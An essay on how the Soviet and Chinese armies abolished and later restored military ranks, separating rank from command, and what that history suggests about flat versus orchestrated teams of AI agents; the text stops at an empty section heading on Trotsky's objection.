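# The abolition and return of military ranks in the Soviet and Chinese armies, and what it says about hierarchical and flat teams of AI agents

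## What is the difference between abolishing ranks and abolishing command?

A military rank is a personal title, such as captain, major or general, which an officer keeps when changing jobs. Two of the largest armies of the twentieth century went without ranks for years. The Bolsheviks, the communist party that seized power in Russia in November 1917, abolished them that December, and the Soviet government brought them back in September 1935. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, dropped its ranks in 1965 and restored them in 1988.

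Many software developers now set several AI programs to work on one task and have to decide whether one of them should be in charge. The Soviet and Chinese armies both tried equality and both gave it up, but how far their experience applies to that decision depends on what exactly they abolished. An army can abolish ranks while changing almost nothing about who gives orders to whom.

### Rank, position, grade and chain of command

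A major who commands a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, has both a rank and a position. "Major" is the rank, and "battalion commander" is the position, which carries authority over the battalion. If the army moves the officer to a desk at headquarters, the officer remains a major, but that authority passes to the successor. Even if the successor is a captain, a lower rank, the soldiers must obey the captain just as they obeyed the major. The encyclopedia article *Command hierarchy* quotes the usual military rule: "Command is exercised by virtue of office". The rule also reserves command for people who hold a rank, so rank is a qualification for the job, not the source of its authority.

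The chain of command is the line of positions through which orders pass down and reports pass up, for instance from division to regiment to battalion to company. A grade is a step on an administrative scale that fixes pay, seniority or the level of a job. Civil services use grades, and an army can have them without having ranks.

The PLA gives its officers both a rank and a grade, and grade determines which unit may command which. *China Announces Reform of Military Ranks* (Allen, 2017) lists "battalion leader" as a grade, usually held by a major but sometimes by a lieutenant colonel. A unit at the grade of corps leader can command a division, but not the reverse. Regulations also have personnel address each other by surname and position, as in "Commander Li".

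An army can therefore abolish ranks, appointed commanders and the chain of command separately. If it abolishes only ranks, the battalion commander is no longer a major but still commands the battalion. If it abolishes only appointment, the soldiers choose their commander, who may well be a major, and must obey that commander until they choose somebody else. Abolishing the chain of command is more drastic, because nobody then has to obey orders. The regiment can only make requests of the battalion, and the battalion commander can only make suggestions to the companies, whatever the commander's rank.

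### What each army lacked, and when

The Bolsheviks abolished ranks and ended the appointment of commanders at almost the same time. *First Decrees of Soviet Power* prints both decrees under the date 29 December 1917 (16 December in the calendar Russia then used). Another edition, *Abolition of Rank in the Army* (1917) by Sovnarkom (the Council of People's Commissars, the new government), dates the decree on ranks a day later. That decree abolished every rank from corporal to general. The other had soldiers elect their own commanders. A battalion now chose its commander at a general meeting, and that commander held no rank.

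It is harder to say how much of the chain of command survived. The army as a whole still answered to the government, but within each unit the decree gave all power to the soldiers' committee and the soviets, the elected councils in whose name the Bolsheviks ruled. Commanders above the level of a regiment needed the approval of the next committee up, which could refuse a candidate only once. If the lower committee elected the same candidate again, the higher one had to approve, so the lower committee had the final say in choosing commanders.

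The election of commanders did not last. In January 1918 the Council of People's Commissars' *Decree on the organization of the Workers' and Peasants' Red Army* (1918) founded a new force to replace the old one. On 22 April Trotsky, the head of the war commissariat, presented the Soviet legislature with new rules for filling the force's posts, which his department was already applying. He said in *The Red Army* (1918) that the rules would "restrict extremely, and in many respects nullify, the right to elect".

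Under the April rules, the battalion commander of a newly formed unit came from a list of candidates drawn up by the local military offices. In a fully formed unit, soldiers could still choose, but only among candidates their superiors had put forward. On campaign, the commander of a separate unit filled the posts below him by appointment. By 10 July, the Fifth Congress of Soviets was demanding that soldiers "implicitly obey" the commanders the government appointed (resolution accompanying Trotsky, 1918, in *Soviet Resolution on Military Matters*).

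The Red Army still had no majors, and soldiers called the battalion commander *kombat*, a contraction of the Russian words for the job. The *kombat* did not have sole charge, because the army placed commissars, political officers who supervised for the party, beside its military commanders. A commissar's signature on an order assured soldiers that it had a military purpose and was not a counter-revolutionary trick. According to Trotsky, commissars had strict instructions not to delay or countermand operations. Sharing command in this way was a real departure from the usual pattern, but it did not abolish command.

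The table sets out the main changes in both armies.

| Date | Change | Personal ranks | How commanders got their posts | Chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 1917 | Bolsheviks abolish ranks and introduce elections | No | Election | Weak; committees hold power in each unit |
| 22 April 1918 | Soviet legislature adopts new rules on posts | No | Mostly appointment | Yes |
| 1924 | Red Army adds 14 "service categories", a form of grade | No | Appointment | Yes |
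| 22 September 1935 | Soviet government restores personal ranks, but not that of general | Yes | Appointment | Yes |
| 7 May 1940 | Soviet government restores the rank of general | Yes | Appointment | Yes |
| 1955 | PLA introduces its first formal ranks | Yes | Appointment | Yes |
| 1965 | PLA abolishes ranks and keeps grades | No | Appointment | Yes |
| 1988 | PLA restores ranks | Yes | Appointment | Yes |

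The Soviet army restored ranks in stages, and general ranks returned only with the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Establishment of Military Ranks* (1940). China's formal ranks were still new when it abolished them. According to Allen, the Chinese communist forces had no ranks from 1927 to 1937, used a borrowed system in parts of the force until 1946, and had no formal system of their own until 1955. They therefore had commanders but no ranks when they won the civil war in 1949.

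In the two armies, ranks and the chain of command changed almost independently. The Red Army went without ranks for almost eighteen years, but it generally elected its commanders for less than four months of that time. The PLA kept a chain of command throughout its twenty-three years without ranks. Trotsky later insisted, in a passage that the Marxist paper Workers Hammer reprints, that what counts is the "commanding position, and not the rank".

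### Flat and hierarchical teams of AI agents

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, and to exchange messages until it has completed a task. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), an American University article on how agents may change army headquarters, calls them "autonomous, goal-oriented software". An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and collects or checks the results. A team is hierarchical if at least one agent can assign, reject or redirect the work of others, and flat if no agent can give another a binding instruction.

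Suppose an online shop wants its checkout to accept discount codes. One agent writes the price calculation, another writes the page the customer sees, and a third writes tests. For a $100 item with a $10 discount and 20% sales tax, the first agent subtracts the discount before adding tax and gets $108. The second subtracts it after adding tax and gets $110, so the test fails.

In the hierarchical version, an orchestrator assigns the three jobs and receives the failed test result. It decides that the discount comes off before tax and tells the second agent to change the page. The second agent does so, even though it may have had a decent case for $110.

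In the flat version, the three agents divide the work among themselves on a shared message board, and the testing agent posts the mismatch there for the other two to read. The job is small, so they will probably resolve it in one exchange. But neither has to give way, and they could also both give way at once. Each would then rewrite its half to match the other's, and the totals would still disagree, but in the opposite direction.

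Hierarchical and flat teams of agents both have communication links, which let agents message one another freely, but only the hierarchical team has authority links, which let one agent give another an order it must follow. The two kinds of link are easy to confuse because an order is also a message. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) separated them by comparing two teams that differed in a single authority link. Both teams had a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager, all of which read and wrote on a shared board, and the workers had the same prompts and tools. In the hierarchical team, the Manager could reject a piece of work and require the worker to redo it, at most twice in a run. In the flat team, the Manager could comment but was told in its instructions that it had no authority to force a revision.

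Even that flat team worked in an order fixed in advance. The Manager passed each job from the Researcher to the Analyst, then to the Writer and finally to the Critic. A team can have no authority links among its agents and still have plenty of structure supplied by a developer. This matters for any comparison with soldiers, because their organisation also came partly from outside the unit.

The Red Army between the summer of 1918 and 1935 was closer to an orchestrated team of agents than to a flat one. An orchestrator has a position but no rank, because a developer gives it authority for one task and it may be an ordinary worker in the next. Similarly, a *kombat* commanded a battalion because he was appointed to the post, without holding the rank of major. On this reading, the Soviet restoration of ranks was a change from one kind of hierarchical team to another.

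### The claim that armies prove agents need hierarchy

HistoryNet's *The Perils of Heirarchy* describes forces with no chain of command as "almost universally self-defeating" and quick to fall to better-organised enemies. Its examples are anarchists and forces whose politics required a committee to plan each operation and all members to vote on it. These forces lacked a chain of command, whatever titles their members had.

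The Bolsheviks set out to remove "all vestiges of inequality" from the army and had every reason to want the attempt to succeed, but they reversed it. Half a century later, the Chinese communists reversed an attempt of their own. In the strongest form of the claim, both reversals happened because of load, the number of messages, decisions or conflicts that each member has to handle in a given time. When load is low, equals can talk things through. As a team grows or events speed up, disagreements arrive faster than discussion can settle them, and members either wait for one another or take conflicting actions until somebody gets the power to decide. The explanation doesn't depend on courage, class or human nature, so if it is right about soldiers, it should also hold for programs that divide up work and disagree about it, and developers who build large flat teams will end up putting somebody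 in charge, as the two governments did.

It is a good argument, better than it usually gets credit for, and it depends on four steps:

1. The two armies were flat during their years without ranks.
2. Their flatness caused failures.
3. Those failures were the reason the governments brought ranks back.
4. AI agents share whatever it was about flatness that caused the failures.

The argument from army history depends on every one of these. If any of them is false, that history no longer supports the claim that flat teams of agents fail. Flat teams might still fail for other reasons, and experiments on agents could show it.

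The first step does not fit most of the period, when a battalion commander in either army held an appointed position, took orders from above and gave binding orders below. The claim is more defensible for the sixteen weeks between the decrees of December 1917 and the rules of April 1918, because elections and soldiers' committees did weaken command and the government did reverse course. But the government brought back appointment at the end of those weeks, and ranks did not return for another seventeen years, so the third step would need a different explanation. The second step is doubtful even for those sixteen weeks, because the army that elected its commanders was the old Russian army after three years in the trenches. Trotsky, who had his own reasons for blaming the previous regimes, thought that the blows it had taken before the Bolsheviks came to power were already bound to destroy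 it.

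## Why did the Bolsheviks abolish ranks and elect commanders, and why did the elections end within months?

Russian officers had lost much of their hold over their soldiers nine months before the Bolsheviks abolished ranks. In March 1917 a revolution brought down the tsar, and the Provisional Government that replaced him had to share authority over the troops with the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' delegates in the capital. In *Order No. I* (1917), the Soviet told every company, battalion and warship to choose a committee from its lower ranks. The committees took charge of the rifles, machine guns and armoured cars, and were to refuse them to officers "even at their demand". Soldiers still owed strict discipline on duty, but off duty they no longer had to salute, and officers could no longer address them as "thou", the form Russians used for children and servants.

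The order told soldiers to elect committees and delegates to the Soviet, but their officers kept their posts. *Order No. I of the Petrograd Soviet, March 14, 1917* (2016), a post on the history blog Roads to the Great War, points out that the order did not let soldiers elect their officers, though many people believe it did.

The officers also kept their ranks. Soldiers now called a general "Mister General" instead of "Your Excellency", but he needed the committee's consent to get at the machine guns. For most of 1917, then, command was very weak even though the army had ranks, and within two years the Red Army would have much firmer command without them.

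### The decrees of December 1917

Getting rid of the officer corps was an old socialist idea. In *The ABC of Communism*, a handbook to the Bolshevik programme, Bukharin and Preobrazhensky recalled that socialists in all countries used to demand an end to the "officers' caste" and the election of officers by the rank and file. According to *The Soviet Armed Forces*, an official Soviet history (Tyushkevich, 1978), the Red Guards, the armed factory workers who fought for the Bolsheviks in 1917, already elected their officers. On 23 November, the Central Executive Committee's *Decree on Abolition of Class Distinctions and Civil Ranks* (1917) abolished noble titles and civil service ranks, five weeks before military ranks were abolished.

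The new government also had an immediate reason to distrust generals. On 22 November it dismissed General Dukhonin, the supreme commander, for failing to carry out its instructions. Tyushkevich records that Dukhonin stayed at headquarters in Mogilev until soldiers, sailors and Red Guards surrounded it and arrested him on 3 December.

The two decrees on the army followed at the end of that month. Sovnarkom's *Decrees on Democratization of the Army* (1917) prints them together under the date 29–30 December, which is probably why editions of the decree on ranks give dates a day apart.

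Under the decree on command, soldiers directly elected commanders up to the head of a regiment. Congresses of their committees chose all higher commanders, including the supreme commander-in-chief. An officer who won no post became a private. He had the right to leave only if he was above drafting age, so a younger officer apparently had to stay and serve under whoever had beaten him.

Under the decree, committees appointed doctors, engineers and airmen from among people with the relevant knowledge, and soldiers could elect a chief of staff only from people with special training. Commanders, including those who led regiments, needed no such qualification.

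The decree abolished ranks, the privileges and insignia that went with them, saluting, decorations, officers' organisations and orderlies (soldiers who worked as officers' servants). Everybody would share a single title, "soldier of the revolutionary army". Sovnarkom presented the decree as a measure for equality, and all six of its clauses deal with status rather than the power to give orders.

Elections also served a political purpose, as Trotsky told the Soviet legislature in April 1918. He said that soldiers naturally demanded the right to choose their own leaders as long as a hostile class appointed the officers, and that this was "one of the methods of class struggle" rather than a way of filling posts. He added that nobody had supposed the improvised commanders of those months could really lead armies in a war. Trotsky had a motive for saying so, because he was asking the legislature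 to end the elections. But Tyushkevich also gives mainly political reasons for them, saying that they opened command to talented men from the working class, made it harder for anyone to turn the old army against the government, and let the government identify the officers who sympathised with it.

### A brigade that elected a private

In *Dissolution of the Old Army* (1918), the newspaper Novaia zhizn' printed a letter from the front, dated 2 February, about the elections in one artillery brigade. The brigade had elected as its commander a private who, the writer complained, understood "next to nothing" about field service. Another private, about twenty years old, commanded the division. The writer added that a committee with no officers ran the brigade and that "every battery lives as it pleases".

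Four batteries re-elected former officers. The writer thought the soldiers were generally friendly to the officers who had lost, but many of those officers found a pretext to leave anyway. Fourteen of the brigade's 42 officers remained.

Most of the soldiers had gone too. Very few batteries kept half their men, and some had 40 left out of 219. Between half and three quarters of the horses had starved or gone to local people, so the brigade had little means of moving its guns. The front-line trenches were empty. The remaining men slept, played cards, drank and waited to share out the brigade's property. One company decided to send a delegation to ask Lenin whether it could divide up the cash.

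This letter is strong evidence against electing commanders, but it isn't conclusive, because several other things were breaking up the army in the same weeks, and most of them had started earlier.

The writer himself linked the desertions to the peace talks with Germany. Very few artillerymen had deserted before the Bolsheviks took power, but in December and January they left in huge numbers as rumours spread along the front, some of peace and others of a breakdown in the talks. The government was also discharging soldiers. Sovnarkom's *Reduction of the Army* (1917) released the men drafted in 1899 on 23 November, more than a month before the decree on elections, and Tyushkevich counts fifteen age groups released by the beginning of March.

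War-weariness went back further still. Trotsky recalled in July 1918 that, long before the Bolsheviks took power, whole divisions and armies had sent delegates to warn the Petrograd Soviet that they would leave the trenches at the first snow unless somebody made peace. When he blamed the Provisional Government's failed offensive of July 1917 in his April speech to the legislature, Martov, a leader of the rival socialist Mensheviks, shouted back that the Bolsheviks had corrupted the army themselves. Martov was at least partly right. *Where Was the Conscience of the Revolution?* (Lonergan, 2017), a study of the party's later quarrels over the army, notes that before they took power the Bolsheviks encouraged democracy among the troops to undermine the old army.

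It is doubtful whether the government wanted the old army to survive. On 30 December, just as the decrees came out, Lenin gave delegates to a demobilisation congress a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the army could withstand a German attack. Less than four weeks later he announced as an achievement that the old army had been "razed to the ground". Trotsky maintained in July that the Bolsheviks had only ever wanted to reorganise the army. But Tyushkevich, who had no opponents to answer, wrote that it had been "essential to break up the old army", and the elections may have served that purpose rather well.

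Even so, the elections probably did some damage of their own. Many officers left soon after losing their posts, taking with them most of the brigade's knowledge of how to run itself. The loss of the soldiers is much harder to blame on the elections, because peace rumours and an official demobilisation also gave them reason to go home. Comparing the four batteries that re-elected former officers with the rest would help, but the letter's figures do not separate them.

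The letter also fits badly with the idea that flat organisations fail under a heavy load of decisions. These soldiers were idle and had hardly any decisions to make. Their brigade broke up because they no longer had a reason to be there. The heavy load came on 18 February, when the German army attacked along the whole front. By then, too little of the old army was left to show how well elected commanders could fight.

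### Trotsky's case against elections

The new Red Army, which had to face the Germans, at first took only volunteers. Sovnarkom's *Decree on Formation of the Worker-Peasant Red Army* (1918) reserved it for the more politically conscious and organised workers and peasants. Each recruit needed a recommendation from a committee, a party or a trade union, and if a whole unit volunteered, its members had to vouch for one another in a roll-call vote.

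In practice the army also attracted men who wanted a meal and a greatcoat. Some collected their first pay and then moved to another unit or left the army, which Trotsky compared to a yard that people pass through. One of the decrees he presented in April required volunteers to stay for six months and punished those who left early with one to two years in prison.

Loosely organised units of workers and sailors, without professional leaders, had beaten the first, weak anti-Bolshevik forces inside Russia, but Trotsky reported that these units now considered their way of organising "bankrupt" against any well-organised enemy. In July he told the Fifth Congress of Soviets that the volunteer army had failed against the Germans despite its enthusiasm. This is the best evidence from the period for the view that flat organisation stops working as the task grows. However, Trotsky was building the alternative,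 and the volunteers were also few, new and badly trained.

By 27 March, Trotsky had decided against electing commanders, a practice he called "politically pointless and technically inexpedient" (Trotsky, 1918, *Trotsky on Labor, Discipline, Order*). He argued that elections no longer had a political purpose because workers and peasants now elected the soviets, so a commander appointed by the soviets already answered to the soldiers' own class. He compared this to an elected trade union leadership appointing its officials. He also warned that an army that chose its own commanders might come to see itself as an independent body with its own laws, a danger he called "military syndicalism".

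This argument justifies letting the government appoint commanders only if the soviets represent the soldiers, and it does not show that soldiers choose bad commanders. The Mensheviks in the legislature did not accept that the soviets represented the soldiers. When Trotsky cited the latest Moscow elections in the Bolsheviks' favour, somebody called out that the figures were false. Another heckler asked whether soldiers now owed their commander "unquestioning obedience", and what they should do if the orders were counter-revolutionary. Trotsky replied that soldiers had to obey any battle order signed by a commissar, and that without this rule there could be no army.

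His technical argument was better. When a unit is just forming, the soldiers don't know one another and few have seen any of the candidates in action, so they have nothing to base a vote on. But the same argument implies that elections become more reasonable as a unit settles down, and the Bolsheviks accepted this in writing. Trotsky (1918), in *The Communist Party and the Red Army*, reprints the theses that the party adopted in March 1919, which treat the choice between election and appointment as purely practical. According to the theses, elections are less suitable for less mature units, and the army can use them more and more widely as soldiers gain experience and cohesion, but in practice it never did.

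Stalin (1919) was blunter in *Excerpt from a Speech on the Military Question*. He told the same party congress that the volunteer army had been under "collective control", had not always obeyed orders, and had surrendered Kazan, a city on the Volga, as a result. The dates weaken his argument, because Kazan fell in August 1918, more than three months after the legislature had restricted elections. Perhaps many units had not yet applied the new rules in the confusion of that summer, but if they had, appointed commanders lost the city.

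The Fifth Congress had already written the new system into a resolution in July 1918. It required every able-bodied citizen between 18 and 40 to serve when called, declared an end to independent detachments, and put each local military office under the strict control of the one above it. The congress also told the war commissariat to punish deserters ruthlessly and to hold commanders and commissars responsible for lawlessness they tolerated.

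Part of the reason for this centralism was that local soviets had seized the old army's equipment and would not give it up, a problem that had little to do with who commanded a battalion. Trotsky complained that almost every rural district tried to keep as many rifles, armoured cars and radio sets as it could, believing this was the best way to defend the revolution. This was sensible enough for each district, but it left weapons in villages while the front went short, and nobody could move them without the power to give the districts orders. This is a stronger case for hierarchy than anything in the letter from the artillery brigade, because the districts failed to cooperate even though they all wanted the same side to win.

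### Former officers and the commissars who watched them

The government needed trained commanders to appoint, but by April 1918 the new military schools had trained only about 2,000 men. Trotsky therefore turned to the officers of the tsar's army, whom the Bolsheviks called military specialists. The government wanted them back in charge of operations, four months after it had stripped them of their ranks and made them stand for election.

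The obvious danger in using former officers was treason, and the Bolsheviks had a precedent for dealing with it. In the autumn of 1917, the Provisional Government ordered the garrison out of Petrograd, citing military necessity. Commissars from the Petrograd Soviet concluded that the real aim was to leave the revolution undefended, and the Soviet refused to carry out the order. Trotsky wanted every former officer to work alongside someone who could judge, as those commissars had, whether a military order had a counter-revolutionary aim.

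*Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (Trotsky, 1918), an order of 6 April, set out the commissars' powers and duties. Orders from a military council, the body in charge of a large formation, were valid only if at least one commissar signed them. A commissar who thought an order unwise could only report his disagreement to the council above, but he could stop the order if he had grounds to believe its motive was counter-revolutionary. Once he had signed, he had to see that the troops obeyed, and he faced dismissal and prosecution if he knowingly allowed disobedience.

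Trotsky admitted that the arrangement was not ideal. In the autumn of 1918 he wrote that there could not be two commanders at once, least of all in battle, and he looked forward to a time when one person could do both jobs. The party revised the commissars' powers several times before it settled the question.

The number of former officers grew quickly. Cliff, a biographer firmly on Trotsky's side, recounts in the chapter *Opposition to Trotsky in the Red Army* a conversation from March 1919 in which Lenin wondered about dismissing them all. Lenin did not know how many there were. Trotsky told him there were at least thirty thousand and claimed that for every traitor, a hundred were dependable.

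### The Military Opposition

Many Bolsheviks disliked what the army was becoming. They had serious arguments and very nearly enough support to win, though their opponents have tended to describe them as hotheads who wanted to fight a modern war with guerrilla bands.

Sergei Gusev, an old party member, argued in a series of newspaper articles in April 1918, which Cliff quotes at length, that the officer's initiative matters less among skilled soldiers because each of them can read the situation under fire and work out a new tactical plan. He also argued that comrades would deal with anyone who shirked, so the army would need no harsh orders against insubordination. He contrasted the "flexibility", "mobility" and "inventiveness" of such troops with the sluggishness of soldiers who only carry out instructions.

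Under Gusev's proposal, soldiers would improvise within an operational task set from above, which leaves a good deal of hierarchy in place. He also assumed that the soldiers were skilled, and in April 1918 most of them were not.

Other critics focused on the former officers. Vladimir Sorin, a member of the Moscow party committee, complained in November 1918 that commanders had too much power and that commissars had become figureheads who signed whatever they received. He cited Panteleev, a commissar whom a court martial had sentenced to death after his regiment deserted, as proof that fear was turning commissars into the commanders' tools. Trotsky answered that Panteleev had fled with the deserters on a steamship they had seized, and a party commission later sided with Trotsky. In December another critic, Kamensky, wrote that the former officers had done no good and a vast amount of harm,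 and that twenty had fled from a single staff during the fighting near Orenburg.

The party voted on the dispute at its Eighth Congress in March 1919. Vladimir Smirnov spoke for the critics, by then known as the Military Opposition, and Cliff sums up his proposal as an army based on democratic control and partisan warfare. In the congress's military section, Smirnov's theses beat Trotsky's by 37 votes to 20, though Lonergan found that the teller had miscounted and Trotsky's received only 19. Trotsky's supporters walked out. Lenin then argued for Trotsky's theses before the full congress, which backed them by 174 votes to 95, with 32 abstentions.

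Lonergan, who worked from minutes that stayed secret until 1989, argues that the delegates worried mainly that the army was slipping out of the party's control, and that the government was arming masses of conscripted peasants who had no interest in communism. If Lonergan is right, most of the opposition wanted to change who controlled the army. Relatively few wanted something like the flat army of early 1918, although the size of the vote could suggest that a third of the party still did.

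Events at Tsaritsyn, later called Stalingrad, support this reading. Kliment Voroshilov commanded an army of about 50,000 there, and Stalin was with him for much of 1918 as the party's representative. Both men expected their subordinates to obey them, but they would not obey the former general whom Trotsky had placed above them. Trotsky demanded two reports a day from Tsaritsyn and often could not get an answer to a simple enquiry. In October he told Lenin that the Reds had a huge superiority in numbers on that front "but total anarchy at the top". The army's commanders were all appointed, yet the chain of command broke because two of them did not accept that orders from above applied to them. Five months later Stalin told the congress that the country needed a "strictly disciplined regular army".

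### A civil war won without ranks

By the end of 1920 the Red Army had beaten its main opponents in the Civil War, the White armies. The Whites had kept their ranks, and their leaders included General Denikin and Admiral Kolchak. The Red Army had no ranks at all, from corporal to general. Tyushkevich credits its victory to centralised control, iron discipline and high morale. These are the causes one would expect in an official history, but they do match what the government had spent 1918 trying to build.

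The Russian Civil War shows that a large army can appoint commanders, make soldiers obey them and win without giving anybody a rank. When the Soviet government decided in 1918 that command was failing, it appointed commanders, demanded obedience, conscripted soldiers and imposed the death penalty on traitors, but it did not bring back ranks. This one victory doesn't prove that ranks are useless, because the Whites lost for many reasons and might have done worse without theirs.

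The Red Army still benefited from the tsarist ranks it refused to award. When Trotsky needed a commander for the southern front in 1918, he chose Pavel Sytin partly because Sytin had been a general. The tsar's army had spent decades sorting its officers by training and experience, and the old ranks of the thirty thousand who served the Bolsheviks still reflected that sorting. A former colonel could no longer use the title, but the people who filled the posts knew he had held it. For commanders from the new Soviet schools, they had no former rank to judge by.

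## Why did the Soviet government restore ranks in 1935?

The tsar's old ranks became a less useful guide to ability with every year of peace. The men who had held them were ageing, and graduates of the Soviet military courses, known as red commanders, were filling the posts below them. In 1923 the army's Political Administration, which ran party work among the troops, reported that former officers held most of the senior posts and red commanders held 95 per cent of the junior ones. Pastukhova (2024), in *Features of Forming the Officer Corps of the Red Army in the 1920s-1930s*, quotes a report from the same years that found the two groups had almost nothing to do with each other off duty.

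In February 1924 Sergei Gusev, who in 1918 had wanted skilled soldiers to work out their own tactics, gave the party's Central Committee a scathing account of how the army managed its people. According to Pastukhova's summary, units had on average replaced half their personnel during 1923, and some had replaced three quarters. Commanders often had only enough time in a post to take it over and hand it on. Nobody had drawn up a clear programme for promoting red commanders.

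A chain of command doesn't solve this problem. Soldiers may know that they must obey the battalion commander, but if the post changes hands twice in a year, they can learn very little from the title about the person who holds it.

### Titles taken from jobs

Commanders all the way up the army had titles like *kombat*. A brigade commander was a *kombrig* and a division commander was a *komdiv*, but each kept the title only while he held the job.

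The 14 service categories introduced in 1924, K-1 to K-14, partly replaced the abolished ranks. The Fandom wiki article *Soviet Armed Forces* calls them "ranks in disguise", because they indicated a commander's experience and qualifications and insignia now showed the category instead of the position. People still had to address each other by job, which led to forms such as "comrade deputy head-of-staff of corps". Anybody who met a stranger had to guess his job from the insignia, so a K-9 was called "Regiment Commander" even if he didn't command a regiment.

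Pastukhova describes the categories slightly differently, as classes of typical posts. If a category belonged to the post, an officer who moved to a more junior post presumably lost it. But if officers kept their categories when they changed posts, the army had already restored something very like rank eleven years before the government openly restored ranks, and the 1935 reform mainly gave it a usable name. The wiki's account of the insignia suggests that the category belonged to the officer, though a wiki is weak evidence.

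Before 1935, Soviet officers had no personal title. Suppose a regimental commander taught at a military academy for two years and then joined the staff of a district where nobody knew him. He would be called an instructor in the first job and a staff officer in the second, and his new colleagues could learn what he had been before only from his collar or his file.

In a small army this probably mattered less. Erich Wollenberg, who served as an officer in the 1920s, recalled in *The Red Army* that the army recognised superiors and subordinates only on duty, and that "every soldier knew his commanding officer with or without badges of rank". Officers and men ate from the same kitchens. In 1924 a corps commander earned 150 roubles a month, about as much as a well-paid metal worker, while a company commander earned 43 and the leader of a small group of soldiers earned 15.

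Wollenberg tells a story from a summer camp in 1925. A private went to his company commander's tent to fetch a map, noticed that the commander's boots were dirty, and cleaned them. Someone filed a complaint against the commander and the secretary of the company's party cell. The commander proved his innocence, but the secretary received a reprimand for failing to teach the soldier class-consciousness, and the regiment's amateur actors put on sketches about boot-polishing under the tsar.

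This equality was already fading by the next year. According to Wollenberg, officers' pay rose steeply from 1926, separate officers' messes returned, and officers and men again kept their distance off duty. Wollenberg had turned against Stalin by the time he wrote and may have remembered the early years too fondly. But if his dates are right, officers were becoming a privileged group nine years before they got ranks.

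### One commander instead of two

The army had also dealt with its most obvious weakness in command, the commissars' say over military decisions, a decade before it restored ranks. According to Pastukhova, this arrangement slowed the army down considerably, but the Bolsheviks did not dare to end it until enough commanders were communists.

At the end of 1924 the Revolutionary Military Council, the army's governing board, adopted a plan for one-man command. Mikhail Frunze, who had replaced Trotsky as head of the army, put it into force with Order No. 234 on 2 March 1925. The commander now had sole charge of fighting, administration and supplies. What became of the commissar depended on the commander's politics:

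- If the commander did not belong to the party, a commissar stayed in the unit but looked after only the soldiers' political education and morale.
- If the commander was a party member, he took over the political work as well.
- In some large formations recruited by nationality, there was no commissar, and a party group at headquarters did the political work.

After the reform, all corps commanders and 54 per cent of division commanders were communists, but only 36 per cent of regimental commanders were. Under the first rule, most regiments would therefore still have had a commissar, though with much less power than before.

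The change was unpopular in parts of the Political Administration, which lost influence to the officers (Whitewood 2012, *The Red Army and the Terror*). Some commanders also disliked it, because they were no longer used to deciding alone or never had been. Still, from 1925 the typical Red Army battalion had one appointed commander, who still had no rank but could give orders without anyone else's approval. In this respect it was more hierarchical than the battalions that had won the Civil War.

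### The statute of 22 September 1935

The Soviet government restored ranks by approving two documents on the same day, a resolution that created personal ranks and a statute on officers' service. The statute set how long officers would serve in each rank, the criteria for reaching the next, and the procedures for appointment. Gusev had complained eleven years earlier that the army had no such programme.

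An officer in the ground forces or the air force could now be a lieutenant, senior lieutenant, captain, major or colonel. The ranks above colonel were brigade commander, division commander, corps commander and two levels of army commander. The government had turned these old job titles into personal ranks, so a brigade commander (*kombrig*) kept his rank after leaving his brigade, and some officers presumably held the rank without ever commanding one. Trotsky thought the government did not dare to bring back the title of general because it had "too ironical a sound" for Russians.

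The navy had its own ranks, from lieutenant to flag officer, and commissars had theirs, from political instructor to army commissar. Engineers, administrators, doctors, vets and military lawyers also received ranks. Most of these people would never lead soldiers in battle, which is a reason to doubt that the reform was mainly meant to fix battlefield command.

On 20 November the government gave the new title of Marshal of the Soviet Union to five men: Voroshilov, who was now the defence commissar; his deputy Tukhachevsky, the army's leading moderniser; Yegorov, the chief of the general staff; Budyonny, the inspector of cavalry; and Blyukher, who commanded the army in the Far East.

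The government explained its decision in the resolution, which Pastukhova quotes. Commanders' work in training soldiers and leading them in battle, according to the resolution, required ranks that clearly reflected each officer's qualifications, length of service, achievements, and "power and authority". Tukhachevsky said that titles would create "a more stable basis" for developing commanding and technical staff. Molotov, the head of the government, wanted "to elevate the importance of the guiding cadres of our Army". According to the official Soviet history, written four decades later, the statute had likewise defined officers' qualifications more clearly and increased their authority and responsibility.

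An American military article from late in the Second World War, reproduced on the website Lone Sentry, adds that the decree made being an officer a lifelong profession, with substantial pay rises as an incentive and a reward for loyalty. But the article emphasizes the commanders' power and authority most.

None of these explanations refers to a breakdown in command. A government might well keep quiet about one, so the omission proves little, but the reasons the Soviet government gave fit what was happening to the army at the time.

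### An army that doubled in size

Until 1934 the Red Army had about 560,000 men. According to Wollenberg, the government raised this to 940,000 in 1935 and to 1.3 million in 1936. Hitler had come to power in 1933 and Germany was rearming, while Japan threatened the Soviet Union from the east.

The army also changed from mostly militia to mostly regular divisions. At the start of 1935, 74 per cent of its divisions were territorial militia, whose men trained near their homes for a total of eight to eleven months over about five years. Wollenberg describes the men of three villages on the steppe gathering as one unit and travelling together to the regiment's depot. Their officers were reservists from the same district. The government soon cut the territorial share to 23 per cent and replaced most of these divisions with regular ones, in which infantrymen served for two years.

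Personal rank is more useful in the second kind of army than in the first. Villagers who train every summer under a man from their own district know who he is and what he can do. In an army of more than a million, officers move between units full of strangers and need a sign of their experience that everybody can read. This explanation depends on size, as does the claim that flat organisations break down as they grow. But soldiers in the Soviet army already had commanders they had to obey, and the shortage was of information about people.

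The army also needed many more officers and had to persuade them to stay. Soviet military schools trained more than 140,000 commanders during the first two five-year plans, which ran from 1928 to 1937. Military academies grew from 3,200 students in 1929 to 20,000 by the end of 1938, and the share studying engineering rose from 30 to more than 70 per cent. Ranks gave a tank engineer a way to advance that job titles such as "division commander" did not, since he would never command a division. This may be why Tukhachevsky mentioned technical staff as well as commanders.

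Better living conditions came with the ranks. Trotsky reported in *The Revolution Betrayed*, which he wrote in exile the following year, that the government planned to build 47,000 rooms for commanders in 1936 and to spend 57 per cent more on salaries than the year before. That was a large number of rooms, given that the old army had only about 40,000 officers. But the army was also growing by 38 per cent between those two years. If the number of officers grew at the same rate, salary spending per officer rose by only about 14 per cent.

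### Trotsky's objection

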